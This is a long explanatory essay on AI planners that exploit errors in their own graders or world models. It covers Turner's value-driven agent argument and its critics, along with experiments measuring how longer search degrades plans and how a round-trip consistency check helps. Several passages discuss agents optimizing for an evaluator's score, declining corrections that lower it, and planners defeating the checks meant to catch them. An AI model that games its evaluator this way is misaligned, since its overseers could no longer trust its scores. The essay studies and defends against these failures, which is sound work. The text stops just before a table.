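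In the thought experiment, value-child arrives at school and meets friends who are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in maths, so he looks for the cause of the problem and a way to remove it. He asks about a homework question and starts to walk away. He doesn't compare all the ways he could spend the morning or look for the plan he would rate as the hardest-working.

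An agent of this kind can also predict the effects of its own thinking. If it wants diamonds and expects a line of thought to end in self-deception about diamonds, it drops that thought because it expects pursuing it to lead to fewer diamonds. Turner therefore claims that the agent doesn't need a grader that is robust to every input. Its judgment only has to be good enough on the plans it considers, and it has its own reasons to avoid considering dangerous ones.

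Value-child can still make mistakes. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and asking a friend to perform it. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that value-child doesn't seek out such errors, whereas evaluation-child does.

### Wanting the outcome or wanting the grade

The difference matters most for infeasible targets, as Foster shows by splitting the grader in two. One part, P, predicts the outcome of a plan p. The other, U, scores outcomes. The grade is

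G(p) = U(P(p))

An agent that maximizes the evaluator's score tries to make U(P(p)) high, whereas an agent that pursues good outcomes tries to make U(o(p)) high, where o(p) is the outcome the plan would really have, and uses P only to estimate that outcome. An infeasible target makes the two quantities differ even when U is correct, as with the closed-off state beside the sword, where the error was entirely in P.

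Suppose each agent could have P corrected at no cost.

| | P left alone | P corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen | Closed-off state | Walk to the shield |
| Grade | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Real worth | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Correcting P lowers the grade from 0.77 to 0.25, so the agent that aims for a high grade has no reason to correct P. The agent that aims to win would benefit, because the correction would raise the actual value of its choice from 0.09 to 0.25. This step of Turner's argument holds, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence or on a trillion plans.

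However, the agent that wants to win also has to find out that P is wrong. If it uses P to judge the correction, it will expect 0.77 without the correction and will decline it. It needs other evidence, such as a record of stepping beside the sword several times without arriving. Zhao and colleagues built a feasibility evaluator whose learning rule extracts that evidence from recorded steps, so an agent with the motives Turner recommends would have good reason to want an evaluator of this kind.

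The argument gives less protection against a faulty U. Value-child judges outcomes by his own values and has no reason to think those values are mistaken. If a training mistake led an agent to value standing next to the monster with only a sword, correcting its predictions would help it reach that outcome.

Planners such as LEAP and Skipper fit neither description neatly. By Foster's test they resemble the agent that optimizes for the grade, because their choices depend on the score and nothing in the search discounts a false one. But they don't control their predictors and cannot block corrections, because the training procedure updates P from outside, even when the update lowers every score.

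### Where the few plans come from

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote the most sustained criticism. He argues that any capable agent must select its plans strongly for something, and that strong selection for a slightly wrong target leads to bad outcomes. Turner explains how this happens when the agent maximizes a grade. Shah says Turner would have to show that it happens less with value-driven agents in order to recommend them.

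Turner reports that he usually considers at most three plans. Shah replies that a short list gives no safety by itself, because the selection may have happened while the list was being made. For example, suppose a planner grades 3,000 plans and takes the highest-graded one. Now suppose a generator instead splits the same 3,000 plans into three groups, uses the same grader to find the highest-graded plan in each, and gives the agent those three. The agent will choose the same plan as before, because the highest-graded of the three is also the highest-graded overall. The grader's errors therefore affect the result as much as in the full search, even though the agent compares only three plans.

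The list of plans would be safer if something other than the evaluator's score had shaped it. Shah thinks that using plans that closely resemble ones people or machines have already tried would meaningfully improve safety in the medium term, but he expects designers to want novel plans eventually, which would bring the problem back. Caselli and colleagues got mixed results from searching near recorded behaviour, which support both points on a small scale.

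Turner answers that the agent's values also govern how it searches. Foster contrasts this with a brute-force planner, which evaluates the consequences of carrying out a plan but not those of the method it uses to generate plans. An agent that also evaluated its method would conclude that grading every possible plan tends to produce one that fools the grader, and would search some other way. Vivek Hebbar, also in the discussion, describes the same step as an agent using its evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and take the highest score", which gets a low rating if the evaluator accounts for its own errors.

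Reflection can prevent the error if the agent has learned how often its searches fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a wide search returns the closed-off state 90 per cent of the time and the feasible walk otherwise, while a narrow search does the reverse. The wide search is actually worth 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.11, and the narrow one about 0.23. An agent that knew the two percentages would search narrowly, but one that relied on its faulty predictor would search widely, because it would expect about 0.72 from the wide search and 0.30 from the narrow one. Turner and Foster assume an agent intelligent enough to know how often its own searches fail. None of the planners in the experiments described earlier has this knowledge, though a designer could supply it by recording how searches of different widths turned out.

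### Instilled values can be wrong too

Shah also asks how the mother gives value-child the right values. She might instead get a child who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond case, designers might accidentally reward the agent for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts led to diamonds in training. They could then end up with an agent that fills the universe with clear quartz.

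Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. People with somewhat different reasons for caring about school can all do well there, and losing one rule about candy doesn't stop anyone from liking candy. This answers the worry that a piece of an agent's values might be missing, but it doesn't adequately answer Shah's examples, in which the agent pursues a wrong influence with all its ability. Turner acknowledges that he has no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and that a value-child with bad values would kill people.

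Foster's defence is that grader optimization requires designers both to build a grader that the actor cannot exploit and to make the actor care about that grader's output. With a value-driven agent, they only have to make it care about diamonds. Adam Shimi, another commenter, put this in terms of difficulty. If instilling a motive has difficulty d₁ and building a secure grader has difficulty d₂, grader optimization has a total difficulty of d₁ + d₂, while the value-driven agent has only d₁.

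Shah doubts that d₂ adds much. He thinks that instilling the right values takes largely the same methods as building a good grader, such as ways of helping people judge an agent's behaviour. He also thinks grading has the advantage that designers need not decide everything in advance. For example, a grader that is uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to finding out. Foster replies that ratings can instil a direct goal without anyone defining it precisely, and that the main benefit of tying an agent to a grader is that changing the grader later changes the agent's behaviour.

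Foster correctly counts a secure grader as an extra requirement. But the sum favours value-driven agents only if d₁ is the same for both designs, and nobody in the discussion showed that it is. For feasibility, the two requirements can be separated in practice. Researchers can measure how often an evaluator passes unreachable targets in SwordShieldMonster, but no comparable test exists for whether an agent wants to reach the target or wants a high score.

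### When a value-driven agent searches widely

Turner wrote a short program to show how a value-driven agent might plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing, has a generative model suggest five changes, and accepts a change if the agent's "diamond shard" rates the predicted consequences higher than those of the current plan. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement, then carries out the plan.

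This surprised Shah, who thought it looked like an ordinary grader optimizer, with the loop that keeps improving the plan as the actor and the diamond shard as the grader. Over 200 rounds, the loop may grade a thousand plans, and each accepted change raises the predicted number of diamonds, whether or not the prediction is right. Turner answered that in grader optimization, the purpose of the search is to get a high grade. He acknowledged that he was still somewhat confused about exactly what counts as grader optimization, which was why he had relied on examples.

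Shah's argument is stronger on this point. The program may well belong to an agent that wants diamonds, but comparing predicted diamonds a thousand times favours overestimates whatever the agent wants. Protection against this has to come from two things that Turner describes in words but the program doesn't specify in any detail: a generative model that seldom suggests plans the agent would misjudge, and an agent that can tell when to stop.

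Dai makes the same point with human examples. People search only a small part of the space of ideas, yet they still join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner suggests that in most of these cases other people have deliberately or gradually shaped the ideas to win converts, so the victims weren't fooling themselves. Dai replies that many such beliefs come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner says this raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. Dai adds that an AI system matching the thinking of a whole society might have to search as much as a society does.

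They also disagree about competition. Dai expects an agent that searches for the highest score to beat one that doesn't, if both start with equal resources. Turner expects the opposite, because the first agent wastes effort on finding plans that its evaluator overrates and on defending itself against them. The earlier experiments don't settle the question in general, but they show that the problem Turner describes does occur, since a larger search budget made Lee and colleagues' gap-guided planner worse until they penalized suspicious plans.

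Another commenter gave a practical reason why planners can't simply stop using scores. An agent may have no existing behaviour to copy and no chance to learn from large numbers of trials. It then has to rely on a world model, and can improve its plans only by optimizing them against a learned measure of success. Many of the robots and offline agents described earlier are close to this situation.

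### Graders that improve while the agent runs

Turner's argument is strongest against a grader that stays fixed while the actor gets cleverer. One critic similarly argued that the examples rule out simple static graders but not better ones. Turner considered and rejected a grader that improves in step with the actor. He says checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but not when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to defeat it.

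*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay, argues that the danger depends on how a main system interacts with the "helper" model that oversees it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if training optimizes it directly for the helper's output, or if it understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal is largely independent of the helper, as when the helper is a tool for inspecting the main system's internal workings.

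That distinction separates some of the planners already described. Lee and colleagues' gap guidance directly pushes plans to exploit the gap predictor's errors. Zhao and colleagues train their generator on recorded states and never reward it for getting a target past the feasibility evaluator. The planner still favours targets that the evaluator overrates, but the generator doesn't learn to produce more of them. They also keep training the evaluator on the generator's latest proposals, which makes it an improving grader in Turner's sense, though it faces very little adversarial pressure.

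Whether a grader can improve fast enough to keep up with a strong opponent depends on how much it learns from each correction. In the discussion of the 2023 essay, one side held that repeated human feedback would eventually make a learned grader accurate. The other side replied that the amount of feedback needed might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits individually, and only linearly if the grader generalized well. Suppose the relevant situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features. A grader that learned one feature from each correction would need about 20 corrections, while one that learned each combination separately would need 2²⁰, or about a million. In the same reply, the other side pointed out that training networks on examples designed to fool them had made them more robust but still very vulnerable to attack.

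## Does longer search defeat the check?

Turner's argument implies that a planner that keeps searching will eventually find a flaw in any learned grader. If so, a feasibility evaluator, a penalty or an executability test would only delay the failure. Researchers can test this by making a planner search longer and seeing whether its plans get better or worse.

Most published results don't show whether longer search defeats the check, because they report how often an agent succeeds when it can replan from new observations, and replanning lets the agent recover from a bad plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) instead follows single searches from start to finish. An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized to fool a neural network. In the paper's illustration, an image classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks "tabby cat" with a probability of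 0.99. A planner that adjusts its actions until a world model predicts success performs a similar optimization, so it may find an input that fools the model instead of a plan that works.

### Thirty plans from one search

The study used three latent world models that other groups had released. DINO-WM computes features of the camera image with a general-purpose vision network and predicts how they will change as the agent acts. JEPA-WM uses the same vision network with a different predictor. LeWM (LeWorldModel) is the compact model to which Caselli and colleagues added an upper level.

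All the tasks were simulated. In Wall, an agent has to go through a door into another room. TwoRoom is a similar task, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Tian and colleagues ran Wall mainly with DINO-WM, and the other two with LeWM. Wall had 148 problems, and the others had 200 each.

The planner uses CEM to search for actions whose predicted final state is closest to an image of the goal. Each iteration scores 300 action sequences and keeps the best 30. A plan has 25 actions, and the model predicts one state for every block of five. After 30 iterations and 9,000 scored sequences, the planner returns the centre of its last sampling distribution as the plan.

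Normally the agent executes only that final plan. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, starting from the same initial state each time. They could then compare the *predicted cost*, which the planner minimizes, with the *true cost*, which is the same distance measured from the image the simulator actually produced.

On Wall, the plan solved 56 per cent of the problems after 11 iterations, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost started to rise after iteration 11. The success rate fell much less on Cube, from 68 to 64 per cent, and on TwoRoom, from 80 to 77 per cent.

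Tian and colleagues summarize such losses as an *adversarial rate*. Of the problems that the plan solves after at least one iteration, the rate is the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, the final plan failed 64 of the 122 problems that had a working plan at some point, a rate of 52 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent on Cube and 7 per cent on TwoRoom.

The rate can make a planner look worse than it is, because a search may lose some problems while it gains others. On Cube, the final plan failed 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but it solved only about 8 fewer overall than the plan from the best single iteration. On Wall, the final plan solved about 25 fewer, so the longer search did hurt performance there.

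Tian and colleagues computed the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages the sampled sequences, weighting lower-cost ones more heavily. Seven combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

Four of the seven were on Wall, where the researchers traced DINO-WM's failures to a mistake in the training data. The agent in the recorded images moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record it as moving only one. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the true change in position, and the search exploited this with plans whose actions are too large. After further training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent. The most extreme results therefore come from a data error that a more careful developer might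 have caught, though the model's validation error looked normal. LeWM's rates of 16 and 17 per cent on Cube probably better show what happens without such an error.

### Why the bad plans look good

An agent could avoid these failures if it could tell which plans were bad. To test whether warning scores could do this, Tian and colleagues took the problems CEM had solved at some iteration and compared later plans that still worked with later ones that failed. They measured each warning score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly.

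The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, so it was almost useless. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest state in the training data did slightly worse than chance on both tasks. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

These scores all depend on the predicted trajectory, which the planner selected because it appears to end at the goal. On Cube, 95 per cent of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be, and on Wall all but one did. Like the closed-off state beside the sword, the predicted state looked normal, but the agent's actions would not lead to it. A penalty on unfamiliar states therefore does little against these plans.

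Another remedy is *action clipping*, which restricts every sampled action to the range found in the training data. It helped on Wall, where many bad plans used oversized actions. Success rose from 39 to 52 per cent, and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, only 3 per cent of the actions were outside the range before clipping. The adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent because the planner could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Success fell from 64 to 61 per cent.

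On TwoRoom, clipping reduced the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 per cent but also reduced success from 77 to 70 per cent. A planner that finds fewer working plans has fewer to lose, so a low adversarial rate alone doesn't mean a planner is good.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues test a plan with what they call the *round-trip check*. A small inverse dynamics network estimates which action the agent took between two consecutive predicted states, and if the estimate doesn't match the plan, the prediction is suspect. Rerunning the world model wouldn't test the prediction, because it would compute the same states from the same planned actions.

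The network has to estimate something that the two states determine. Suppose an agent moves along a line across an open floor, and each action is a distance to the right. Here are two possible blocks of five actions:

- Block A: 1, 1, 0, 0, 0
- Block B: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

Both blocks take the agent two units to the right. The world model predicts only the state at the end of a block, so A and B have the same first and last states, which don't show when the agent moved. If the two blocks are equally common in the training data, the best guess at the individual actions is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Its squared error is 1 for either block, so a planner that penalized this error would penalize two good plans. A network that estimates only the sum can output 2, which is correct for both.

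Suppose the planner proposes actions that add up to 4, but the model predicts that the agent will move two units. The network reads back 2, so the squared mismatch is (4 − 2)² = 4. The check detects this inconsistency in the prediction without executing any actions.

The residual, r, is the average squared mismatch over all the blocks in a plan. The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + λr

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The planner recalculates λ in every iteration from how much the costs and residuals of the current candidates vary, which keeps the two terms on a comparable scale.

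The idea of adding such a penalty to the cost comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which compares each planned action with the one that an inverse dynamics model recovers. *ACID* reports better planning with four world models on six tasks, or the same accuracy with much less computation. The two methods have the same target when the world model predicts a state after every action, but differ when it predicts one state for several actions, as in the models that Tian and colleagues studied. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the sum of those actions explained 96 per cent of the variation in the sum, while one trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

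The table gives the percentage of problems solved for each of the two targets, using the same small network for both. "Single plan" means the agent executes the final plan without replanning.

| Method | Wall, single plan | Cube, single plan | TwoRoom, single plan | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39 | 64 | 77 | 88 | 70 | 85 |
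| Check on single actions | 64 | 71 | 78 | 76 | 75 | 83 |
| Check on the sum | 76 | 79 | 81 | 89 | 81 | 87 |

Checking individual actions still helped when the agent planned only once, because an error in the sum also makes the individual actions wrong. But when the agent could replan, it lowered success on Wall from 88 to 76 per cent. This tests only the target that Seo and colleagues chose, not their complete system, which uses a different kind of network. Tian and colleagues argue that no network could recover what the two states leave undetermined, and the example with blocks A and B supports them.

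The check on the sum added 0.2 to 3.1 per cent to planning time, and the small network took 4.5 to 15 minutes to train. With replanning, the check made almost no difference on Wall. The standard procedure there stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans start to get worse, so it already avoids most of the problem.

### Steering the search without labelling plans

A detector needs a threshold that separates good plans from bad ones across many problems. A planner only compares candidates for the same problem, so a penalty can help if it is usually larger for the bad candidates. The penalty changes the planner's choice when the difference in residual, multiplied by λ, exceeds the margin by which the model wrongly scores the failing plan above the good one.

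The next table shows, for all 13 combinations, the percentage of problems that a single plan solved. The adversarial rate is for the planner without the check.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68 | 24 | 55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52 | 39 | 76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47 | 37 | 41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32 | 56 | 94 |
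| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17 | 62 | 72 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16 | 64 | 79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14 | 71 | 75 |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8 | 82 | 81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7 | 77 | 81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7 | 86 | 80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6 | 67 | 52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0 | 92 | 88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0 | 100 | 92 |

The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and five of those gains were statistically significant. The smallest gain relative to the size of the problem was on Reacher, where the agent moves a jointed arm by applying torque. Torques don't simply add up to a movement, so their sum poorly describes what the arm did.

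Five of the six planners with low adversarial rates did worse with the check, though some of the differences are small. JEPA-WM lost 15 points on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. When the model is already accurate where the planner searches, the penalty has few bad plans to remove and can push the planner away from good ones. Tian and colleagues recommend not using the check on such planners, and suggest first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems. This is easy in a simulator, which can return to the same starting state 30 times, but harder with a real robot, which can't undo an action such as dropping a glass.

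### Longer searches with the check in place

These gains all come from searches of 30 iterations. Tian and colleagues also ran CEM with twice as many iterations and, separately, with three times as many candidates per iteration. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved by a single plan, first without the check and then with it.

| Search | Sequences scored | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
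| 300 candidates, 30 iterations | 9,000 | 39 / 76 | 64 / 79 | 77 / 81 |
| 300 candidates, 60 iterations | 18,000 | 28 / 65 | 64 / 82 | 75 / 80 |
| 900 candidates, 30 iterations | 27,000 | 45 / 78 | 59 / 78 | 76 / 85 |

On Wall, doubling the search from 30 to 60 iterations lowered success by 11 percentage points both with and without the check, so the check did not slow the decline. Success was still far higher with the check, and at 65 per cent it exceeded what CEM alone achieved at its best iteration. On Cube and TwoRoom, success with the check barely changed. No search ran longer than 60 iterations, so the results don't show where the decline on Wall would stop, or whether success would eventually decline on the other tasks.

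Other measurements suggest why the check helps at first. The researchers executed 50 candidates from the same iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also a difference in true cost. By iteration 20, this share was still 80 per cent with the check but had fallen to 44 per cent without it, so CEM without the check was selecting mostly for model error. A similar measurement at iteration 60 would show whether the later decline has the same cause.

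More candidates did less harm than more iterations, although the planner scored 27,000 sequences instead of 18,000. This differs from the simple picture of the optimizer's curse, in which the number of scored options is what matters. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a mathematical limit for that picture. If a planner picks the best-scored of N fixed candidates, and the errors are independent of the candidates' true costs, the expected true cost of its choice exceeds the lowest available by at most

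2σ√(2 log N)

where σ is the size of the model's errors. This grows very slowly. Going from 9,000 candidates to 18,000 raises the limit by only 4 per cent, which would hardly explain a fall from 39 to 28 per cent on Wall. The formula assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, whereas CEM chooses each new batch according to the scores of the last one. Repeated iterations can therefore take the search to a region where the model's errors are larger, and σ itself grows.

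### Other tests of wider search

A larger search often helps. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small search (5 iterations of 64 candidates) with the usual one (30 iterations of 300), using JEPA-WM and a version of DINO-WM from the JEPA-WM release. The larger search raised single-plan success on all three tasks with both models. With JEPA-WM, success rose from 12 to 67 per cent on Push-T, from 62 to 77 on PointMaze and from 27 to 74 on Wall.

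These results don't rule out a later decline in success. Tian and colleagues also found that success on Wall rose for the first 11 iterations, and a comparison of two search lengths can't show a peak between them. The two studies' results for JEPA-WM on Wall are fairly close: a single plan from a full CEM search solved 74 per cent of problems in one and 71 per cent in the other.

Zhang and Li compared the best-scoring candidate with a random one from the final iteration of the search. The best-scoring candidate succeeded much more often after the small search, but the two succeeded about equally often after the large one. The score had helped the search find a good region but could no longer identify the best plan within it. Zhang and Li also trained two new scorers that ranked a fixed set of candidates better, but neither raised the planner's success rate. A check that does well on a fixed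 test set may therefore do little for a planner, since the planner keeps changing the set of candidates.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, found much greater harm from a wider search. Using LeWM in a simulated cube task, they increased the number of candidate plans from 72 to 288 and picked the one with the lowest predicted cost. For targets that specified only a position, the share of chosen plans that worked when executed fell from 37.5 to 6.2 per cent, although every larger set contained a plan that worked.

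They then replaced the usual distance to the goal with a learned reachability cost, which reflects how an agent can get from one state to another, not just how similar the two states are. As the search widened, the share of chosen plans that worked fell from 28.1 to 18.8 per cent. This is a loss of about a third, whereas the ordinary score lost more than four fifths of its successes. The learned cost made the planner much more robust to wider search but not immune, which resembles the Wall result. The test had only 32 sets of candidates for each kind of target, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

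How the planner makes its final choice may explain part of the difference between these studies. Li and colleagues picked the single lowest-cost candidate, which is the choice most exposed to a freak error. Tian and colleagues used CEM, which returned the centre of a distribution fitted to the 30 best candidates, so one badly overrated candidate had less influence. The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is similar: it takes a weighted average of a group of low-cost candidates that start with similar actions. On 75 test problems, this raised success by 28 percentage points with 72 candidates and by 19 points with 288. Like a planner that stays near recorded behaviour, it gives up some of the search for the lowest cost.

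A designer can also search less, but no single stopping point suits every problem. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the search on one version of Push-T from 9,000 scored sequences to 2,400, and the agent still succeeded 96 per cent of the time. On Wall, however, Tian and colleagues found that stopping CEM at the best iteration succeeded only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a full search with the check.

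### Planners that target the check

Once the residual is part of the cost, the planner also searches for plans with a small residual. These can be plans the model predicts accurately, or plans where the model and the small network make compatible mistakes. CEM searches by sampling, without any information about how the small network works. A stronger attack could use the network's gradients, which show how to change each action to lower the residual fastest. Tian and colleagues did not test such an attack, although they note that gradient-based attacks have defeated many detectors of adversarial images.

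The sword-and-shield example shows how an attack might succeed. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a step to the left will leave the agent holding the shield and standing beside the sword on the ground. The small network compares the two predicted states and infers a step to the left from the agent's change in position. That matches the planned action, so the residual is close to zero, even though the prediction is wrong about the items. The forward comparison by Lu and colleagues could catch this error if its separate model had learned that agents never lose a sword.

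Researchers have worried since at least 2019 that planners might exploit the check itself. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an attack on the agent's own model. They trained a network to remove noise from recorded trajectories and penalized plans that it changed a lot, a penalty similar to the later restoration gap. They recognized that the planner might also exploit weaknesses in such a network, but argued that theirs would avoid this problem because it directly learns which small changes make a trajectory more typical, instead of learning a score for how typical it is.

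Their experiments support the penalty more clearly than that argument does. On halfcheetah, the simulated runner, they compared CEM with Adam, a gradient-based planner. Without the penalty, Adam failed completely, while CEM earned an average return of 10,955. With the penalty, Adam earned 12,796 and CEM 12,967. The penalty therefore kept the gradient-based planner from failing in this task, but Boney and colleagues did not look for plans designed to defeat the denoising network. Lee and colleagues later found that a larger search could exploit the separate network they had trained to predict the restoration gap.

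A stronger optimizer doesn't always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how much the return predicted by gradient-based and sampling planners exceeded the return they received. The planners overestimated their returns by 2.05 to 2.19 with a planning horizon of 10 steps, and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. A purely gradient-based version overestimated slightly more than the others at the longer horizons, but a combination of gradients and sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

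Unlike the actor in Turner's argument, none of these planners works out how its evaluator functions. The closest parallel outside planning is reward model overoptimization, in which a policy trained against a learned reward model keeps scoring higher after its real performance has begun to fall. A direct test of the round-trip check would be to run a gradient-based planner on the combined cost, retrain the small network on the plans that fooled it, and repeat. If each round left fewer successful attacks, the check could improve along with the planner. If new attacks remained just as easy to find, a designer would need to limit the search or add a check that does not share the model's errors.

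## Does the fault lie in the proposals, the predictions or the scores?

To repair a planner rather than just add a check to it, a designer needs to know which part is at fault. The generator may propose bad targets, the world model may mispredict where actions lead, or the score may rate the wrong outcomes as close to the goal. The agent's success rate doesn't show which fault occurred, because any of them can leave the agent in the wrong place.

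Researchers use two tests to tell these faults apart. In the first, they replace the generated targets with ones that someone has already reached, and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. If the agent then succeeds more often, the generated targets were causing some of its failures.

In the second, they execute plans in a simulator and compare each plan's predicted cost, Ĉ, with its true cost, as Tian and colleagues did. Both costs measure the distance to the goal in the world model's own encoding. Lin and Zhao (2026), in *CARE-WM*, call the true cost the *realized cost*, C, and add a *physical cost*, J, based on the true positions of the objects, which the planner never sees.

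If Ĉ and C rank the candidates differently, the predictions are at fault. If C and J rank them differently, the score is at fault, and better predictions won't help.

### Replacing the proposals

*PILOT*, the robot planner that uses evenly spaced frames of a generated video as subgoals, gives an example of the first test. CEM starts from actions that a separate robot policy suggests and searches for actions whose predicted result matches the current subgoal. In the oracle version, the frames come instead from an expert's recording that began in the same state, while the spacing rule, the policy and the world model stay the same.

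The table gives success rates in simulation. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten two-stage tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and Push-T is the block-pushing task.

| Task | Attempts | Generated subgoals | Expert subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, short | 30 | 80% | 90% |
| Push-T, medium | 30 | 63% | 93% |
| Push-T, long | 30 | 53% | 83% |
| LIBERO-10 | 50 | 60% | 88% |

Better subgoals clearly help, but the expert frames differ from the generated ones in several ways. The paper lists unreachable subgoals as one possible cause of the gap, along with poor timing, low image quality and videos that never show the finished task. Caselli and colleagues' oracle subgoals left a similar ambiguity. A further test could delay and blur the expert frames to match the generated ones in timing and sharpness. Any remaining gap would be stronger evidence of unreachable subgoals.

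The size of the gap doesn't measure the generator's share of the blame either. Without the policy's suggestions, success on LIBERO-10 falls from 60 to 22 per cent, a loss of 38 points, compared with the 28 points gained from expert subgoals. Some attempts probably fail only when both the subgoals and the search are poor, so improving either one would make them succeed.

### Whether a generator can avoid infeasible proposals

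Zhao and colleagues chose not to repair generators because they assume that some infeasible proposals will always remain. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) prove a version of this claim for robot policies that turn random noise into actions.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The safe steering actions form two separate groups, and every action between them leads into the obstacle. The generator turns a random number z into an action, and a small change in z changes the action only slightly. Some values of z produce a safe left turn and others a safe right turn. As z moves between them, the action has to pass through the unsafe middle. The values of z that produce these unsafe actions fill an interval, so the generator will sometimes draw one, even with more data or a larger network.

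How often it happens depends on how steeply the action changes with z. In an invented case, actions below −1 or above 1 are safe, z follows the standard bell curve, and the generator outputs L·z. The action is unsafe when z falls between −1/L and 1/L, which has probability

2Φ(1/L) − 1

The error rate is 68 per cent when L is 1, 8 per cent when L is 10, and 0.8 per cent when L is 100. Soh and Lim's general lower bound gives the same figures here, so no generator that divides its output evenly between the two sides, and changes no faster, can have a lower error rate. Under the theorem, the error rate must be above zero, though it can be too small to matter.

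The proof also assumes that the generator covers both sides and that nothing in it makes a sudden choice. The problem therefore doesn't arise for a generator that always turns left, though its actions are less varied, or for one that first chooses a side and then generates an action for that side. Soh and Lim recommend the second design, but point out that the component choosing the side must then avoid infeasible choices. So "unavoidable" applies only to one family of generators.

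Their definition of an action includes a target pose, but they don't discuss pictures of subgoals. The same reasoning would apply to a picture generator whose output varies smoothly with its input noise. In the sword-and-shield game, such a generator could produce blends of two real boards that match no state, such as an agent spread faintly over two squares. This could explain some impossible pictures, but it explains closed-off states less well because those are sharp, ordinary boards.

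A second argument concerns precise tasks, such as fitting a peg into a hole. Suppose actions have d dimensions and the valid ones all lie within a distance δ of a thin surface with k dimensions. The volume they can occupy then shrinks in proportion to δ^(d − k). If d − k is 2, halving δ leaves a quarter of the volume, so the generator has to concentrate its outputs four times as densely to succeed equally often. Diffusion models can do this through many small refinement steps. The minimum number of steps in Soh and Lim's analysis grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so this barrier is much less severe than it first appears.

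Better proposals help even a planner that already has a verifier. A generator that picks a useful action 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. A verifier can reject the bad plans, but each extra sample gives a fallible verifier another chance to approve a bad one. If one plan in a million is valid, a planner needs about three million samples for a 95 per cent chance of drawing a valid one. If it could use the verifier's feedback to double that share after every failure, 21 samples would be enough.

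### Retraining on what the planner finds

Many planners search directly over actions instead of generating subgoals. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran the execution test on two such planners in PointMaze, a simulated maze. They subtracted the predicted distance to the goal from the actual distance and called the result the *model-simulator gap*. Both distances use the same encoder, so the gap isolates prediction errors.

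With a gradient-based planner, the gap between predicted and realized distance grew during the search, because the predicted distance fell while the realized distance did not. CEM showed almost no gap, but that result may depend on the maze. Tian and colleagues found that CEM with DINO-WM, the world model used here, lost no working plans in PointMaze but lost half of them on Wall.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the world model. One, *online world modeling*, runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and adds the states that actually result to the training data, so the world model learns from the regions those actions lead to.

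*Adversarial world modeling* needs no simulator. It makes small changes to a recorded state z and action a, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state z′ anyway. The model's parameters θ are chosen to minimize the average of

max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

where f is the world model and the maximum covers all changes δ_z and δ_a within a set limit. A single gradient step finds an approximately worst change.

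The table shows success rates when the agent can replan.

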